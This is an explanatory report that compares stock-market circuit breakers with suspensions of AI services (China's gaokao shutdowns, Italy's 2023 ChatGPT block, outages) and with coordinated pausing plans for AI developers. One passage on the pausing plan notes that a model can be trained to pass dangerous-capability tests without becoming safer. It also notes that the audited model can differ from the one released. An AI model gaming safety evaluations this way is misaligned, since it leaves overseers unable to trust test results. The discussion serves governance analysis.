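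When the index had fallen 7%, the central system sent out a breach message. Each listing exchange then stopped trading in its own securities and sent back a separate halt message for each one, more than 9,000 in all. The central system passed these on, and the other venues stopped. The relay took a fraction of a second, during which other venues could still trade securities that the listing exchange had halted. NYSE Arca matched a trade of 100 eBay shares more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq, where eBay is listed, had halted them.

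During the halt, the listing exchanges kept accepting orders but did not match them. By the end, the highest bid on Nasdaq for the main fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 was $205 and the lowest offer was $187. Orders at those prices would normally have traded immediately. About 25,000 shares to buy and 25,000 to sell had accumulated at overlapping prices around $193, so an auction price near that level could fill most of them.

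The public price feed carried almost no updates during the halt, and only traders who paid for the exchanges' own data could track the orders. This unequal access conflicts with the aim of giving all investors time to assess the market.

Reopening auctions began at 9:49:13. Other venues had to wait for the listing exchange to reopen each security before they could trade it. Cboe's exchanges also hold back any restart message that arrives before the 15-minute halt ends, according to the CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020).

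Most auctions went smoothly, but not all. IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 2* compares two funds. The main S&P 500 fund had last traded at $276.35 and reopened at $276.30. A Vanguard fund of energy companies had last traded at $45.84. Arca extended its auction three times before the fund reopened at $54.00, almost 18% higher, and a single-stock pause halted it again 16 seconds later.

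### What went on trading

Options exchanges had to stop trading in about 900,000 separate contracts when the halt messages arrived, and some were slow to do so. Across the four halts, they executed about 5,000 options trades after the market should have stopped, about 4,800 of them on Nasdaq's six options markets. The exchanges cancelled these trades as obvious errors. Nasdaq later changed its systems to remove the delay, according to the SEC.

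The CME did not receive the central system's messages. Its staff heard the NYSE announce each halt on the conference call and then stopped trading in the index futures by hand, about a minute after the trigger. Roughly 4,400 futures and options on futures traded in that time, and the CME let the trades stand. If all of them had been E-minis, they would have been worth about $550 million with the index around 2,500. That is about an eighth of the fund manager's sale on 6 May 2010, so the trades were probably too small to move prices much.

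The telephone was by far the slowest link between the markets, and none of the Working Group's four recommendations addressed it. An AI provider that learned of a joint suspension by telephone would face a similar delay, or a longer one if nobody was already on the line.

### How prices moved afterwards

The Working Group gives the times and index moves below. Each fall is measured from the previous day's close.

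| 2020 | Trading stopped | Auctions began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| Monday 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| Wednesday 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 9 March the index recovered to 5.5% below Friday's close soon after the halt, then slipped again. It also rose briefly after the halt on 12 March before falling further. On 16 March the halt came one second into the session, before most S&P 500 shares had gone through an opening auction on their listing exchange. Trading resumed at lower prices, which recovered over the day but fell again in the last 35 minutes, after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August.

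The halt of 18 March was the only one to follow hours of ordinary trading. The index rose after the opening, began to drop at about 10:45 and reached the trigger just before 1 p.m. It kept falling when trading resumed, but regained almost half of its loss by the close.

### Did the halts calm trading?

The Working Group concluded that the halts "appear to have had the intended effect of calming volatility" and had done no harm. Its main measure was quote volatility, which is how much the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moved from one second to the next. Quote volatility was high early on the halt days and dropped soon after trading resumed. For company shares, it settled at about the level of other days between 24 February and 1 May. For funds, it came close to its pre-crisis January level. In its closing summary, the Working Group applied the January comparison to quotes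 in general, which overstates what it had found for company shares.

The SEC did not find the volatility figures persuasive. US share prices normally swing most at the opening and settle during the morning, whether or not there is a halt. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, so the Working Group had almost no trading from before those halts to compare with trading after them. In some less heavily traded securities, volatility seemed to rise after the morning halts.

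The midday halt of 18 March allows a better comparison, and there is little sign that it calmed trading immediately. According to the SEC's reading of the charts, volatility rose in some securities after trading resumed. The number of shares on offer at the best prices also fell at about 1:30 p.m. for smaller companies and less active funds, but it was back to normal by 2 p.m.

In the minutes before that halt, the number of shares on offer at the best prices was close to January's level for most kinds of security, so trading may not have needed to stop. Hui Chen, the economist whose model shows how the prospect of a halt can lower prices, told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index neared its trigger in March 2020. He thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts. His view fits Greenwald and Stein's theory, in which a halt helps when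 buyers cannot tell what price they will pay.

The Working Group's other evidence is mostly about the restart. All S&P 500 shares reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. They reopened fastest on 18 March, when firms had gained practice and every share already had a recent price. On the three days with morning halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as opening auctions alone had in January. That is reassuring but not a high standard, because trading in the main S&P 500 fund before the opening on the halt days was already five to nine times as heavy as in January.

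After the reopenings, rising prices triggered more single-stock pauses than falling prices did, except on 18 March, when the two were about equal. Funds on Nasdaq had the most trouble and were more likely to pause again than funds on Arca or Cboe. Unlike those two exchanges, Nasdaq did not then extend a reopening auction when the price landed outside its limits, though it has since adopted the same procedure. This comparison is better evidence on how to restart a market than the volatility figures are on whether to stop it, because the two groups of funds went through the same halts under different rules.

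Nobody can say how prices would have moved without a halt. During the same fortnight, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates almost to zero on Sunday 15 March and announced support for short-term lending on the 17th, when the government also backed payments to households. The index rose 6% that day. These measures make it nearly impossible to attribute any effect that took days to appear to the halts. They are less of a problem when judging the minutes just after a reopening, because the rate cut, at least, came while the market was closed.

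The Working Group was also judging its own members' work, since the exchanges ran the halts. Its outside advisers came from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu, all large traders or investors in these markets. The group knew the systems well and reported the late options and futures trades plainly, but it had reason to prefer a familiar rule to one that would require reprogramming.

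The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), a trade body, has a similar interest. Its study, *Circuit breakers and market quality*, found that after the halts, returns stabilised on average, trading became cheaper and selling pressure eased. It also found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before a halt, which counts against a magnet effect.

Academic findings are more mixed. Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, used a difference-in-differences method, comparing the change around the halts with the change in a group the halts did not affect. They found that prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. They judged that the halts still helped to stabilise the market. A weakness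 of any such study is that every US share stopped at once, so the comparison has to come from other days or other markets.

In *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, an MIT commentary written soon after the halts, Kodres observed that prices fell faster as they approached the trigger, and she took this as a sign of the magnet effect. Her observation need not contradict the WFE's finding, because prices can fall faster even with fewer aggressive sellers if buyers withdraw. Kodres also thought halts were worth keeping because they let firms process trades and give the futures clearing house time to check whether its members can pay and to ask them for more money.

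There is good evidence that the exchanges can stop and restart the whole market without breaking it, but little evidence that the halts calmed investors.

### Keeping the triggers where they were

The early halts worried some members of the task force that had begun reviewing the rule before the crisis. They considered starting the rule at 9:45, using a higher trigger for the first 15 minutes, or relying on overnight futures and stopping shares only at 13%. They kept the rule as it was because the opening is often the most volatile part of the day, serious news could break at 9:29, and traders had grown used to the halts by the third or fourth. The task force did persuade the CME to widen its overnight limit from 5% to 7%, so that traders could see from futures before the opening whether shares were heading for a halt.

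In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC proposed raising the 7% trigger back to 10%, because selling in China had seemed to speed up as prices neared the 7% trigger there. The Working Group disagreed. Since 1962 the S&P 500 had fallen 7% below the previous close on only 16 days, four of them in March 2020. Twice that month the index neared a trigger without reaching it. It fell 6.07% on 11 March before turning back, and 12.18% on 16 March, short of the second trigger at 13%. The one Working Group member who had also served on the subcommittee no longer supported the move to 10%.

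Two near misses are weak evidence that a trigger does not draw prices toward it, and the 13% trigger would have halted trading for only another 15 minutes. Nobody has seen how the American market behaves near the 20% trigger, which would close it for the day, and the Working Group drew no conclusion about that.

It also compared the S&P 500 with six other share indexes, the E-mini and the largest index funds. It kept the S&P 500 partly because the price of a single product can jump for no good reason. On 21 December 2020, for example, the main S&P 500 fund rose from about $365 to $378.46 and fell back to $367.50 in less than a second.

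### Yearly tests and a report after every halt

The 2012 rule was still a trial in 2020. When the NYSE asked to make it permanent, the SEC objected that the proposal did not provide for continuing review of the rule or require the exchange itself to take part in tests. The NYSE added both requirements, and the SEC approved the rule on 16 March 2022, two days before the trial would have expired. IEX (2022) then proposed the same change to its own rulebook.

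The exchange must now join every industry-wide test. The trading firms it designates must take part in at least one test a year and confirm that they can receive the halt and restart messages and send orders afterwards. If a firm's systems fail to process a message, the firm must tell the exchange which message failed and, if it knows, why.

While preparing for a test in June 2019, the exchanges found two problems that might otherwise have surfaced during a real 20% fall. The exchanges planned to reopen in different ways the morning after such a fall, and the central system would have rejected official closing prices sent during the closure. They corrected both problems in March 2020, the same month as the four halts.

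Within six months of any halt, the exchanges and FINRA must send the SEC an analysis with recommendations. They must also review the rule whenever the market falls more than 5% or an exchange changes how it reopens after a halt, but they need to write a report only if they want a change. Regulators planned regular reviews in 1988 and again in 1997. Tying the review to an event may work better, because a 5% fall is harder to overlook than a scheduled date.

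According to the SEC, US trading stopped market-wide on five days between October 1988 and March 2022, or about one trading day in 1,700. It stopped twice on 27 October 1997, and the other four days were those in 2020. There appear to have been no market-wide halts since.

### Seoul, where halts became common

South Korea has had a similar rule since 2000. Trading stops for 20 minutes if the main share index, the KOSPI, falls at least 8% from the previous close and stays there for more than a minute, according to Bloomingbit's *A ‘promised rebound’ within 30 days*. The KOSDAQ, a market with many technology companies, has its own halt. Both markets stopped on 5 August 2024, the sixth halt for the KOSPI in 24 years. Both stopped again on 4 March 2026, the first halts of that year. The table lists eight of that year's halts.

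| 2026 | KOSPI trading stopped | Reported reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | About 11:20 a.m. | A continuing rout, which also stopped the KOSDAQ | The Korea Times |
| 8 June | Soon after the opening | Falling US chip shares and fear of higher interest rates | The Korea Times |
| 23 June | 2:33 p.m. | Foreign investors selling large technology companies | The Korea Times |
| 26 June | 12:10 p.m. | A broad sell-off led by Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix | Herald Business |
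| 13 July | 1:28 p.m. | New strikes between the United States and Iran | The Korea Times |
| 28 July | 10:14 a.m. | Doubts about spending on AI | The Korea Times |
| 29 July | 12:31 p.m. | Doubts about spending on AI | The Korea Times |
| 6 November | 9:03 a.m. | A fall in US technology shares | The Korea Times |

Published counts of Seoul's trading halts in 2026 differ slightly. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counts the November halt as the year's tenth, but other reports bring the total to eleven. Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026) counted five by 26 June, Fortune (2026) reported four in July, and Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) described another on 15 October, before the one in November. On either count, Seoul halted trading about once every four weeks, and on more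 days in 2026 than the United States had in the previous 38 years.

The halts did not reliably end the selling. On 4 March the KOSPI was down 8.1% at about the time trading stopped, and it closed down 12.06%, slightly worse than its fall after the 11 September 2001 attacks. On 23 June it was down nearly 10% shortly after trading resumed, according to DSIJ's *KOSPI Trading Halted for 20 Minutes*. Korean investors used to expect a rebound the day after a plunge, but by mid-July Financial News (2026) was reporting that plunges were followed by further losses.

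A new kind of fund may have made the swings larger. Leveraged funds tied to single companies went on sale in Seoul in late May, and halts then became much more frequent. Suppose a fund promises twice a share's daily return and holds $100 of investors' money, giving it $200 of exposure to the share. If the share falls 10%, the fund loses $20, leaving it with $80 of investors' money and $180 of exposure. It must then sell $20 of that exposure to bring it back to twice the investors' money. Portfolio insurers also had to sell after prices fell in 1987. But the worst day of the year came in March, before these funds existed, and the war and doubts about AI spending would have moved prices without them.

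Before 1998, US triggers were fixed in points, so they became too sensitive as share prices rose. Seoul's trigger is a percentage, which adjusts for the level of prices but not for their daily volatility. An 8% fall would have been exceptional in 2019, but by the summer of 2026 such falls were common enough that a halt meant for emergencies regularly interrupted trading.

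## AI services that have stopped, alone and together

AI companies have no rule like the exchanges' for stopping and reopening together, but their services sometimes stop. Rival Chinese companies have switched off the same feature during a national exam, an Italian regulator's order made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for four weeks, and any service can break down. None of these stops was a response to a dangerous model, but they give some evidence of where users go when a service stops and what losses the stop causes.

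### Exam week in China

From 7 to 10 June 2025, the companies behind China's most popular chatbots stopped them from answering photographed questions during the hours of the gaokao, the university entrance exam held over several days each June. About 13.4 million students sat the exam that year, and for many of them it is the only way to impress a university. Examiners ban phones, but a student who smuggled one in could otherwise have photographed a question and asked a chatbot for the answer.

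*Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* (Ding, 2025) and *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (City News Service, 2026) describe what each service blocked. For *高考期间禁用AI拍题答疑？* (伍 and 霍, 2026), two reporters in Shenzhen gave four of the same services a screenshot of a mock exam paper.

| Service (company) | Exam hours, June 2025 | Test on 7 June 2026 |
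|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Photo recognition off | Refused the paper |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | Refused every uploaded picture | Not tested |
| Qwen, or Tongyi (Alibaba) | Recognised other pictures, refused exam papers | Refused the paper |
| Quark (Alibaba) | Question answering off, image recognition on | Not tested |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Recognised landscapes, rejected exam questions | Refused the paper |
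| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | Similar restrictions | Refused the paper |

Kimi's block was probably the easiest to build, because it did not have to distinguish exam questions from other photos. It also affected more people who had nothing to do with the exam. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reported that the restrictions also affected some university students.

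Doubao's notice in 2026 told users that the feature would reopen after each exam session. When reporters tried Doubao outside an exam centre at 8:30 a.m. on the first day, the block was already in place. An iPhone displayed the notice about the exam, but a Huawei phone showed only a failed upload.

It is unclear whether an authority ordered the suspension. The education ministry had issued rules on AI in schools a month before the 2025 exam, but as Ding describes them, they barred students from handing in AI-generated answers and did not require companies to switch anything off. In late May 2026 Doubao's customer service said that photo-based problem-solving would stop during that year's exam, although official notices had not yet arrived. Baidu said its business division had received no directive, and it made no commitment. A representative of iFlytek, another AI company, had no concrete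 instructions either but thought all the major models would probably be limited in some way. These answers suggest that the companies expected official guidance and that some would have acted without it. On 29 May the state broadcaster CCTV reported that the major platforms would block the feature, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses*.

The companies also knew what could happen to a service that helped someone cheat. During the 2021 exam, a student in Hubei province was caught searching for answers with Xiaoyuan Souti, an app that finds solutions to photographed homework questions. Its maker said it had reported the case and had not given the student an answer. Two other companies stopped offering photo searches for homework answers that August, and by December regulators had suspended apps of this kind (Lee, 2021). A chatbot company that kept its photo feature running through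 the exam might have gained a few users for a few hours, but it would have risked a similar punishment.

Several other things made this suspension easy. Everyone knew the dates months ahead, so nobody had to measure a trigger or argue about whether it had been reached. In this respect, the suspension resembles an exchange's normal closing time more than a circuit breaker. The companies stopped only one narrow use of the service, which gave ordinary customers little reason to leave. The main foreign competitors were also absent from the market, since OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China.

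A helper outside the exam hall could still have run an open-weight model from Alibaba or DeepSeek on a private computer. But the student would have had to send out a photograph of the question and receive an answer, which the exam's own security is meant to prevent. Such gaps mattered less because the suspension was a second barrier behind the ban on phones.

Rival AI companies can therefore switch off the same feature for the same hours, and do it again a year later. The case is much weaker evidence that they would do so when stopping is expensive, because each company probably had good reason to stop even if its rivals did not. The two providers in the earlier invented example had no such reason.

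### Italy without ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an urgent order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The regulator mainly objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company itself then blocked users in Italy, according to the European legal database IRIS Merlin.

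The order named one company, and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, kept working. Whether Italians could turn to another general chatbot is disputed. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, write that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reply that Bard did not launch in Europe until July 2023, nor Claude until May 2024. The second account is more convincing because it gives launch dates, and most Italians probably could not use either product without a workaround.

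OpenAI and the regulator negotiated the restart. The company offered a meeting on 3 April, and its managers spoke to the Garante's commissioners by video two days later. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists nine demands, of which OpenAI had to meet the first seven by 30 April. Those seven included a public explanation of how it used personal data in training, a way for people to object, and an age check for users in Italy. The Garante would suspend its order once OpenAI had met them.

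ChatGPT returned on 28 April, DW reported. The Garante still required OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and to submit a plan for stronger age checks by 31 May. It also kept the right to act again if the company's changes fell short.

A halted share market reopens after a set time, but ChatGPT stayed off in Italy until OpenAI had fixed specific problems, and nobody could have said on the first day how long that would take. For the first twelve days, OpenAI had no definite way to get the service restored. The written list of required fixes then gave it one.

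### What the block did to programmers

The block gave economists a rare chance to see what people lose when an AI service suddenly disappears. Several studies used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, because it records the time of every edit. They compared how programmers' activity changed after the block in Italy and in neighbouring or similar countries that kept ChatGPT.

The best-known result comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023). Kreitmeir and Raschky finished this first version of their paper within three weeks of the block. They followed 8,193 GitHub users, 1,786 of them in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. Their preferred measure was the release, a finished version of a program that other people can download. On the first two working days of the block, Italians who listed a company or other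 organisation on their profile were about 50% less likely to publish a release. The difference had disappeared by the third working day.

That figure depends on very few events. About 54% of the Italians in the sample, or roughly 960 people, listed an organisation. Users in that group published a release on about 2.4% of days, so around 23 of the Italians would normally have published one on a given day. Halving that means about a dozen fewer people publishing each day, for two days. The economists found no clear drop in the same users' overall activity or in two broader measures of output, and no effect on users without an organisation.

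Their 2024 paper replaces the first version and does not repeat its main finding. It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and compares the four working days before the block with the four after. Italians' overall output did not change measurably. They became less likely to close issues, the bug reports and requests attached to a project, but they had done so on only about 1.4% of days to begin with. Users who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think wrong answers from ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down, though they add that ChatGPT might simply have distracted them.

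Bonabi and colleagues followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, including the four weeks of the block, and found a loss.

| Study | Period | Change among Italian users |
|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Two working days before and after | Releases down about 50%, only among users who listed an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Four working days before and after | No clear overall change; newer users more active for two days |
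| Bonabi and colleagues | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 6.4%; newest users down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues counted new projects, code changes and proposed changes. The quarter of users who had joined most recently accounted for almost all of the loss in output, and they had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced users showed no clear change in output. Use of programming languages new to the user fell by 8.4%, though the evidence for this is weaker.

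The two teams agree that experienced programmers managed without ChatGPT, but they disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that a four-day window is too short to show a real effect, since software takes longer than that to write. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because their own estimate for the first week alone is a drop of about 8%, in almost exactly the days for which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change. The teams also used different comparison countries, separated new from experienced users differently, and measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much. The block probably reduced programmers' output only slightly on average, perhaps by a few percent, and its effect on beginners is uncertain.

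ChatGPT was also only four months old then. Programmers now hand whole tasks to AI agents, so the loss from a similar block today would probably be much larger.

Other Italian professionals fell behind foreign competitors who still had the service. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found that Italian financial analysts, who forecast companies' profits, used less AI-generated text during the block and issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. This was also a competitive disadvantage, but for the customers rather than the company whose service had stopped.

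*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), an earlier paper by the same team, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, reports that Italian companies more exposed to the technology underperformed less exposed ones by about 9% during the block. That seems too large an effect for a month without one chatbot. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules for other AI products, or something else may have lowered the same companies' share prices.

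### Getting round the block

Many Italians looked for ways to use ChatGPT during the block. A virtual private network, or VPN, hides a user's location from websites by routing the connection through a computer in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky used search patterns in other EU countries to estimate how often Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the block. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, searches were 52 percentage points above that estimate on Google's scale, which measures a topic's share of all searches. The excess faded over the next three days and averaged about 21 points for the week.

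Searches for VPNs don't show how many people used one, and daily figures for VPN use were not available, so they also looked at Tor, a free network that hides a user's location. That week, about 9% more Italians than expected connected through Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to detect. The evidence shows that some people still reached the service, but not how many.

Those who got through had in effect migrated to the same service that had stopped, which was possible only because OpenAI still ran it everywhere else. Some users will always get around a suspension in one country this way. In China, the companies themselves switched off the feature across their main market, and appearing to be in France would have helped a user there only if it gave access to the blocked foreign services.

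The evidence that people moved to Copilot is weaker. Bonabi and colleagues reasoned that if programmers had switched to it, output should have fallen less in projects whose languages Copilot fully supported. Output fell by 5.2% in those projects and by 8.5% in projects whose languages it did not support. Switching would produce a gap in this direction, but this one is small enough to be due to chance. Copilot also charged a fee, while ChatGPT had a free version.

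### When a service breaks down

An outage is an unplanned halt of a single service. It resembles the New York Stock Exchange's technical failure of July 2015, when other venues took over much of the trading. Large AI services fail fairly often. For example, ChatGPT was partly unavailable for more than ten hours on 10 June 2025. The companies do not publish figures on how many users move to a rival's service during an outage, so the best evidence on migration is indirect.

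Most people who use chatbots already have an alternative. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a survey in which only 17.6% of respondents used a single AI platform, and many used two or three. Most of those who had changed their main chatbot had left ChatGPT, including 11 of the 14 who switched to Claude and 18 of the 21 who switched to Google's Gemini. These numbers are small, and they cover permanent switches made for any reason, not temporary ones. Still, someone with two apps on the same phone can switch between them in seconds.

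Some software can do the same. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Four popular applications were each using several models at once, and use of a new model typically jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks of its release. However, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly replaced the previous Sonnet and took little use from other companies' models. Developers who use OpenRouter have chosen a tool that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more readily than most.

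Other software is slow to adapt even with warning. AI companies regularly retire old models, after which requests to those models fail. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examines how open-source applications responded. Anthropic gave about two months' notice for most of the retirements studied, and between 79% and 98% of the affected applications switched models only after the retirement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's retirement came with nearly four months' notice, yet 98% of the 53 applications using it still switched late. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would withdraw its Assistants API, only 13% of the affected applications switched late. Developers may have planned further ahead because that change required them to rewrite code, not just replace a model's name.

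Developers who miss a deadline set two months ahead are unlikely to have a substitute ready for a sudden failure. Banks and hospitals would presumably do better than open-source projects, since volunteers maintain many of those in their spare time. In a short outage, then, people would switch to other services quickly, but much of the software would stop working.

Some evidence suggests that work is lost this way. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages. This suggests that at least some investors did not switch immediately to an equally good service.

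Rival services may also lack the capacity to take on a failed service's users. Large models run on expensive chips, and a company has little reason to keep many of them idle. In an invented example, three services handle 60, 25 and 15 out of every 100 requests, and the largest one fails. If half of its users try the other two, the load on those services rises from 40 requests to 70, an increase of 75%. If they can handle only 20% more than their usual load, they can take 8 of the 30 extra requests, and the rest will fail or wait. On 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity all had trouble on the same morning. Some press reports suggested that users leaving ChatGPT had overloaded the other two, but nobody has shown that this was the cause.

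Services can also fail together because they share a supplier. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large part of the web, cut many users off from both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Such an outage gives neither company much advantage over the other, and a market-wide halt has the same effect among exchanges. However, competitors that don't use the same supplier stay open.

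### How many customers would leave for good?

A company's decision to stop alone depends largely on how many customers would leave and how long they would stay away. In the earlier example, the fault costs provider A $20 million and a day without sales costs it $10 million, so A would stop alone if it expected to lose less than another $10 million to B. It would lose $10 million if 1% of its customers left for 100 days, or if 10% left for ten days.

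The habit of using several services has two opposite effects on this sum. More people leave during a stop because leaving is easy, but those who already use both services don't have to close an account or learn anything new, and can come back just as easily the next morning. If 30% of A's customers left and stayed away for one extra day, A would lose only $3 million more. Business software may follow the reverse pattern. Few developers would rewrite a program during a stop of a few hours, but those who did would have little reason to change it back.

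None of the three kinds of stop measures these numbers directly. The Chinese companies stopped together, and only in a small part of their business. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for a month, when most Italians had no comparable chatbot to switch to. It had about 100 million weekly users worldwide by that November, but this figure does not show how many Italians had not returned. Outages are the closest to one company halting alone, but customers may judge an accidental breakdown differently from a deliberate stop made because a model might be unsafe. Some might trust a company more for stopping deliberately, while others might take the announcement as a reason to avoid it. Pauses in training, such as OpenAI's in 2026, do not help either, because users keep their service throughout.

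There is even less evidence about a stop by all the leading services at once. In Italy, users without a ready substitute tried to regain access to ChatGPT. If ChatGPT had been unavailable everywhere, a VPN would not have helped, and they would have had to wait or use something worse. Today they could also turn to smaller companies' services and to open-weight models, which are far better than those available in April 2023.

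## AI developers' plans to pause or slow together, and antitrust law

AI companies and researchers have given more thought to pausing the development of models together than to suspending services together. Two researchers drew up a detailed plan in 2023, and in September 2026 the heads of several leading companies publicly supported a joint slowdown. A joint suspension of services would need agreement among the same companies and would face the same legal obstacle, US antitrust law, which bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. It may forbid the companies to stop together even where each could lawfully stop alone.

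### Pausing when any developer's model fails a test

*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, begins with tests for dangerous capabilities. A tester might try to get a model to find software flaws that a hacker could use, or to help design a biological weapon. By 2023 developers had begun to commission such tests, but nobody had settled what should happen if a model failed one. Alaga and Schuett, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposed five steps.

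1. Developers or outside auditors test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also holds back similar models and related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and hold back their own similar models and research.
4. The developer isolates the model, looks for the cause of the failure and adds safeguards, preferably with a third party overseeing the work.
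5. Work resumes only once the model meets a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

The plan is mainly for a pause, but it includes a suspension in which developers would restrict access to similar models already in use. Since nobody can recall an open-weight model, Alaga and Schuett want participants to offer their most advanced models only through services they control. They give this measure just a few lines and omit it from their side-by-side comparison of versions of the plan.

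The four versions differ in who can make developers stop. The last column of the table gives the antitrust risk of each, as assessed by the lawyer Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*

| Version | Who checks that developers comply | Who decides when work resumes | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally; the public and whistleblowers apply pressure | Each developer for itself | Low |
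| Pausing agreement | The other developers, under a contract with penalties | The developers together | High |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor, which has a contract with each developer | The auditor | Intermediate |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator | Largely removed |

Alaga and Schuett see the voluntary version of pausing together as a stopgap, because the attraction of money or prestige may outweigh public pressure. They consider the mutual auditor the most promising version for the near term, since one organisation would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer. They want pausing to become a legal requirement eventually.

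A developer that has agreed by contract to stop might still carry on and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett suggest penalties tied to revenue and large enough to deter this. In the earlier invented example of two AI providers, each was $30 million better off keeping its service running, whatever the other did. A penalty of more than $30 million would have made stopping the better choice for both.

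In one survey, 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause development after detecting sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The question did not mention rivals, so the result is weak evidence that they would support a laboratory pausing because of a rival's model.

### How the plan differs from a market halt

A single published number triggers a market-wide trading halt, whereas under Alaga and Schuett's plan a set of tests would trigger a pause, and they leave open how badly a model must do to fail. They want pauses to be rare because pausing is disruptive, but they also want the tests to catch every dangerous model. Such tests may be unreliable, and developers would have reasons to manipulate them. A company could train its model to pass without making it safer. A leading company might trigger a false alarm to hold back its competitors, and one that had fallen behind might do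 the same to catch up.

Under a joint rule, each developer would also pause for the others' false alarms. Suppose five developers each test four models a year, and a safe model has a 5% chance of failing by mistake. A developer that paused only for its own failures would expect one mistaken pause every five years. Under the joint rule it would expect one every year, with about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one in a given year. Exchanges avoid this problem because they all use the same index.

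The plan's reach is also less certain than that of the US trading halt. The halt covers every share, so no exchange has to decide which ones the trouble affects. Developers would have to decide which of their models were similar to the one that failed. Alaga and Schuett suggest comparing design, size, training data and computing power, but they do not say how close the match must be. Depending on how broadly similarity is defined, the plan could stop most of the industry or almost nobody. Alaga and Schuett also concede that even one developer outside the plan might cause severe harm.

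The model that outside auditors test can differ from the one a developer releases. Alaga and Schuett note that this happened with OpenAI's GPT-4. They suggest comparing digital fingerprints of the two models, but developers often keep updating a model after release, so a match on the first day may not last.

Speed matters less for a pause in training than for a halt in trading. A developer could learn of a failed test by email or from the auditor, and an hour's delay would make little difference to training that takes weeks, though it would matter much more in a suspension of AI services.

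Trading halts and AI pauses differ most in how they end. A paused developer, like OpenAI in Italy in 2023, would have no fixed date for restarting. It would have to show that its model was safe, which might take months or prove impossible. Whoever judged the evidence would have great power. If the developers judged it together, each would have a say in when its competitors could restart.

Restarting could also be dangerous, because developers might improve their methods on small models during a pause and then apply all the improvements at once to a large one, producing a sudden jump in ability. Alaga and Schuett propose restricting work on capabilities during the pause as well. They admit that this is difficult, because some techniques for making models safer also make them more capable.

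### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop their largest training runs for six months. None did, and Felstead's explanation is that no laboratory had any assurance that the others would follow.

In a 2026 essay on AI systems that design their own successors, the Anthropic Institute said Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. According to Felstead, who discussed the essay that June, the Institute wanted any pause to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Stock exchanges specify the same three things in their rules for trading halts.

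In July, employees of AI laboratories published a statement, Pacing the Frontier, which described pressure on companies "not to unilaterally slow". The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of development. The AI Daily Brief pointed out that they signed as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

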